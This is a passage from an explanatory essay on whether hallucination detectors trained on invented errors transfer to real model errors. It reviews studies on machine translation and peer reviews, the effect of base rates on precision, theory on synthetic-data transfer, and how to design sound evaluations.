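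In the second row, detectors trained on real XSum errors did worse on CNN/Daily Mail than detectors trained on invented ones. Real errors from one dataset can be as poor a guide to another dataset as invented errors are, so a detector's performance depends on how closely its training errors resemble the ones it has to detect. This supports the first premise, but it also means that well-chosen invented errors could train a better detector than badly chosen real ones.

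*Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) tested a detector that other researchers had trained to find replaced words in translations. Those researchers had made the training data by replacing random words in correct translations and using a language model to make the result fluent.

Guerreiro and colleagues ran a German–English system on about 1.3 million ordinary sentences and scored its translations with several detection methods. They took some of the worst-scoring translations from each method, 3,415 in all, and had professional translators label them. The translators found 294 hallucinations, defined narrowly as translations detached from the source. For example, a sentence about expensive bus and subway tickets in Stockholm became a description of a hotel near the station. Wrong names counted as ordinary translation errors.

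The trained detector was among the worst methods at finding hallucinations, and the vast majority of the translations it flagged were correct. Guerreiro and colleagues had expected both problems. The detector was trained on small, fluent errors, so its training data probably contained nothing like the hotel sentence, and it could flag a harmless synonym as a replaced word.

The narrow definition put a detector trained to find single wrong words at some disadvantage. But the detector would still have done poorly under a broader definition, because most of the text it flagged contained no error at all.

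The simplest method worked best among those that didn't need a reference translation. It flagged the translations whose words had the lowest average log-probability under the translation system. In a sample of 200 translations flagged this way, only a third were correct. The study may overstate how many hallucinations each method finds, because the translators saw only translations that at least one method had scored badly. But that affects all the methods, so it doesn't explain why the trained detector did so much worse.

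### High scores without a test on real errors

Four years later, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026, *Fact over Fiction*) also used corrupted text to train a detector, for errors in Sinhala-to-English translation. They started with correct English translations and swapped names, changed numbers, replaced words with their opposites, exchanged subjects and objects, or had a translation model rewrite the English with erratic word choices. Many examples combined two of these changes. They trained and tested the detector on a balanced set of 15,000 examples, with no Sinhala sentence in both the training and test parts.

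The detector reached an AUROC of 0.970 on corrupted translations it hadn't seen. To check whether it was comparing the two languages, the researchers removed the Sinhala sentence. Its AUROC fell to 0.507, so it did depend on the source. But a separate detector trained without the source still reached 0.850, so the corrupted English was often recognisable by itself, a shortcut like the one HaluEval's long answers provided.

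The study then ran the detector on eight systems' ordinary translations of 1,485 sentences. It flagged between 51 and 433 translations per system, but nobody labelled the translations, so these counts don't show how many hallucinations it found or missed. The detector had earlier raised false alarms on 4.5% of correct reference translations. At that rate, it would flag about 67 of 1,485 correct translations, so all 51 flags for the system with the fewest could be false alarms.

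Obeysekara and Jayatilleke acknowledge that they have not verified that training on invented errors transfers to real ones. They also identify their labelling method as a likely source of false alarms, because it compares words by spelling. If the rewritten English had "stated" where the original had "said", the training data marked "stated" as a hallucination.

Their results on log-probability are almost the reverse of those of Guerreiro and colleagues. On the corrupted translations, log-probability had an AUROC of only 0.880, and the best combination of methods gave it no weight. One reason may be that log-probability measures a system's uncertainty about its own output, and the system did not produce these errors. The studies differ in language, detector and definition, so the comparison is loose. Still, a developer who chose a method by its score on invented errors could easily discard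 the one that works best on real ones.

### Twenty real errors in 1,161 reviews

The most direct evidence for transfer to real errors comes from HalluPeer, the set of peer reviews with inserted errors. Lin and colleagues had already shown that their detectors worked on errors from other models, but those errors were also invented.

To test detectors on real errors, two experts compared 1,161 human-written reviews from NeurIPS 2024 with the papers under review. Without seeing any detector's output, they found 20 reviews that made a false or unsupported claim about the paper. The researchers then ran several prompted models and detectors trained only on invented errors in reviews from another conference, ICLR 2024.

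| Detector | Real errors found, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 1,141 | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on invented errors | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on invented errors | 16 | 264 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 14 | 388 | 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 85% |

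Training on invented errors helped both Qwen models find more real errors with fewer false alarms. The models learned something useful about real errors, because simply flagging more often would have raised more false alarms.

Training improved detection less than the perfect detection rate suggests, because Qwen3-32B had already found 19 of the 20 errors without it. The one-error difference could easily be chance. Even the perfect score is uncertain, since a detector that catches 86% of such errors would find all 20 about 5% of the time. The drop in false alarms from 337 to 252 is the more reliable result.

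The gain was much larger on invented errors than on real ones. At the review level, the prompted Qwen3-32B caught 61% of the errors inserted into NeurIPS reviews, and the version trained on ICLR reviews caught 85%. Training also cut the false-alarm rate on these reviews from about 36% to 13%, calculated from the published precision and recall, but on the real reviews it cut the rate only from 29.5% to 22.1%. Lin and colleagues inserted errors only into reviews that agreed with the conference's summary of the reviews, so their clean examples may have been tidier than ordinary reviews.

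The real errors also seem to have been easier to find than the invented ones, perhaps partly because the experts noticed the most obvious errors. Any subtle errors they missed would count as false alarms when a detector found them. However, when Lin and colleagues had experts directly inspect 200 of the detector's flags in a larger set of reviews, the experts confirmed only 11 (5.5%). This is close to the 7% in the main test, so missed errors probably don't account for many of the false alarms.

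Some of the 11 confirmed errors closely resemble inserted ones. One reviewer wrote that a paper's system used the language model Phi-3 when it used Phi-2, and another called a lower bound an upper bound. These errors show that a detector trained on machine-made errors can catch natural ones, but they come from human-written reviews, and a language model writing reviews might make different mistakes.

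The untrained Qwen model's result matters most for the first premise. A large language model has already learned a lot about checking claims against a document before it is trained on any example errors, so it depends on those examples less than the small detectors of 2021 did. Other tests on real outputs support the same conclusion to varying degrees. Detectors trained on PsiloQA worked on answers from other datasets, and detectors trained on steered errors did reasonably well on real ones, though not as well as those trained on the original labelled errors.

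### Why most of the flags were wrong

The detector flagged all 20 reviews that contained errors, but it also flagged 252 of the 1,141 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. Because so few reviews contained errors, only about one in fourteen of its 272 flags was right.

The base rate is the share of all outputs that are hallucinated. If it is r, then

precision = r × recall / (r × recall + (1 − r) × false-alarm rate)

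In the review data, the base rate r is 1.7%, recall is 100% and the false-alarm rate is 22.1%, which gives a precision of 7%. The next table keeps recall and the false-alarm rate fixed and changes the base rate.

| Setting | Outputs that are hallucinated | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth questions, smallest Llama 2 model | 52% | 83% |
| A balanced test set | 50% | 82% |
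| ChatGPT responses checked for HaluEval | 19.5% | 52% |
| RAGTruth questions, GPT-4 | 4.9% | 19% |
| NeurIPS 2024 reviews | 1.7% | 7% |
| Machine translation, lowest rate in earlier studies | 0.2% | 1% |

The detector distinguishes correct from incorrect answers equally well in every row. Most of its flags on a weak model's answers would be right, but most of its flags on GPT-4's would be false alarms. As models improve, a detector has to raise fewer false alarms to stay equally useful.

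This doesn't show up on a balanced test set, where the same recall and false-alarm rate would give the detector an F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.14 on the real reviews. AUROC doesn't show it at all, because it doesn't depend on how common hallucinations are.

Balanced training sets cause a related problem. A detector trained on equal numbers of faithful and hallucinated outputs learns to give probabilities that are correct when half of all outputs are hallucinated. Suppose it gives a review a 90% chance of containing an error, which is odds of 9 to 1. Where only 1.7% of reviews contain one, the odds have to be multiplied by 0.017/0.983:

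9 × 0.017/0.983 ≈ 0.16

That corresponds to a probability of about 13%. For the true probability to reach 50%, the detector would have to output about 98%. A developer who knows the base rate can make this correction without retraining, but it works only if the detector's probabilities were accurate on the balanced data and the real errors are similar to the training errors.

Obeysekara and Jayatilleke report that their thresholds, tuned on balanced data, flag too much real output. Thresholds set under artificial conditions can also flag too little. Guerreiro and colleagues tried a rule from earlier work on translation systems handling unfamiliar kinds of text, where hallucinations are common. It flagged two of their 1.3 million ordinary sentences.

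Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more errors. To catch all 20 errors and have at least half its flags be right, the Qwen detector could raise at most 20 false alarms, a rate of 1.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 raised only three false alarms but missed three errors.

Whether 7% is good enough depends on how the flags are used. An automatic filter that blocked every flagged review would suppress 252 sound ones. As a first screen, the detector would let an editor check 272 reviews instead of 1,161. Lin and colleagues suggest this second use, with a person or a stronger model making the final decision.

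### When transfer can be expected

The theorems in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) cover any yes-or-no classifier trained on synthetic data, but they all assume that the same labelling rule applies to synthetic and real examples. Hallucination datasets often break this assumption. For example, omissions counted as hallucinations in SmurfCat's GPT-4 prompt, but SHROOM's annotators accepted them. More of this data can't fix the problem, because the detector is learning the wrong rule.

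If the rule is the same, transfer depends on whether the synthetic data covers every kind of output that occurs in real use. No kind can be too much rarer in the synthetic data than in use. If no kind of output is more than C times as common in use as in the synthetic data, a detector's error rate in use is at most C times its error rate on the synthetic data (assuming each output has one definite label).

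When Zhang and colleagues classified errors by type, about 31% of the chatbot's real errors fitted none of their named types, compared with only 5% of GPT-4's invented errors. A detector that caught every error of the named types and missed all the others would catch 95% of the invented errors but only about 69% of the real ones.

When the synthetic data covers real errors well, adding more of it brings a detector closer to the best possible one, but the guarantee improves slowly. For a model flexible enough to represent the correct rule, the bound on extra errors shrinks with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

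If the synthetic data doesn't cover the kinds of errors that real models make, there is no general guarantee that a detector trained on it will catch them. Odunlami and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible classifier can be almost perfect on synthetic data and almost always wrong on the real examples that the synthetic data leaves out. No test on synthetic data, however large, can reveal this failure, and it can happen even when the synthetic examples look very similar to real ones.

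A guarantee is possible again if neither the detector's score nor the correct label can change abruptly between similar examples. Suppose a detector gives an output a score of 2, where positive scores mean "hallucinated", and the score can change by at most 4 per unit of distance. The verdict then can't flip within a distance of 0.5. If the correct label also can't change within that distance, a correct verdict on a synthetic example holds for every real example in that neighbourhood. The extra error on real outputs is at most the share of them that lie outside all such neighbourhoods.

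This condition is hard to meet for hallucinations. "Lillian Richter was born in 1915" and "Lillian Richter was born in 1932" differ by one number but have opposite labels, and many paired datasets consist of examples like these. If distance is measured by wording, the neighbourhoods would be tiny. A detector would need an internal representation that places the two sentences far apart because only one agrees with the source.

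The researchers experimented on images rather than text. They had a model describe 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears, then used the descriptions to generate 32,200 synthetic counterparts. To show that the worst case can exist, they trained a classifier on correctly labelled synthetic images and wrongly labelled photographs. Its error rate was as low as 0.5% on synthetic images and as high as 99.25% on photographs. Ordinary training wouldn't produce such a classifier. When they trained 90 architectures on synthetic images alone, those that made fewer errors on synthetic images generally also made fewer on photographs.

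In a simpler experiment, the synthetic data was gradually moved away from the real data. At one distance, some training runs still produced the best possible classifier, while others produced one no better than guessing. One good result could be luck, so a developer should train a detector several times before trusting a method.

The theory also suggests a check that needs no labels. A developer can train another classifier to distinguish the synthetic outputs from the deployed system's outputs. If it succeeds almost every time, the synthetic data probably doesn't cover real use. But the check can reject useful data, because the classifier may rely on punctuation or another feature unrelated to hallucination. In the image experiments, a classifier could separate synthetic images from photographs almost perfectly, yet performance on one still predicted performance on the other.

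### What a sound test needs

A test should use outputs from the system's ordinary use, chosen without looking for errors. Invented errors are still useful for finding weaknesses, such as a detector that never flags a wrong date, but they can't show how often that weakness matters. Belikova and Rykov argue that a score depends on both the detector and the benchmark, so even two scores on real outputs may not be comparable.

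Human annotators should label the outputs using a written definition, preferably without seeing the detector's verdicts. If the detector marks spans, the scoring method also matters. Belikova and Rykov treated one annotator's spans from Mu-SHROOM as a detector's output and compared them with the majority of the other annotators' marks. The average F1 was 0.65 when they counted matching characters and 0.29 when the spans had to match exactly. A detector with an exact-match score of 0.29 might therefore perform as well as a human annotator.

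The test should also preserve the natural error rate, which can require a lot of labelling. At a rate of 1.7%, people would have to label almost 6,000 outputs to find 100 errors. Sampling flagged and unflagged outputs separately and weighting the results requires less labelling. Suppose a detector flags 2,300 of 10,000 outputs. People label 300 of the flagged outputs and find 21 errors, then label 700 of the unflagged ones and find one.

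- Errors among all flagged outputs: 21/300 × 2,300 = 161
- Errors among all unflagged outputs: 1/700 × 7,700 = 11
- Estimated recall: 161/(161 + 11) = 94%

The 7% precision estimate is fairly reliable. The recall estimate is much less reliable because it depends on a single missed error. The true error rate among unflagged outputs could plausibly be as high as 0.8%, which would mean about 61 missed errors and a recall of 73%. A developer who needs to know what the detector misses should spend most of the labelling budget on outputs it didn't flag.

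Finally, the outputs should come from several models, including some that weren't used to make the training data. Results should be reported separately for each model, since an average can hide the fact that a detector works only on the weakest model's outputs. When a developer replaces the model behind an application, the kinds and frequency of errors may change, so the detector needs testing on a new sample of labelled outputs even if it hasn't changed.
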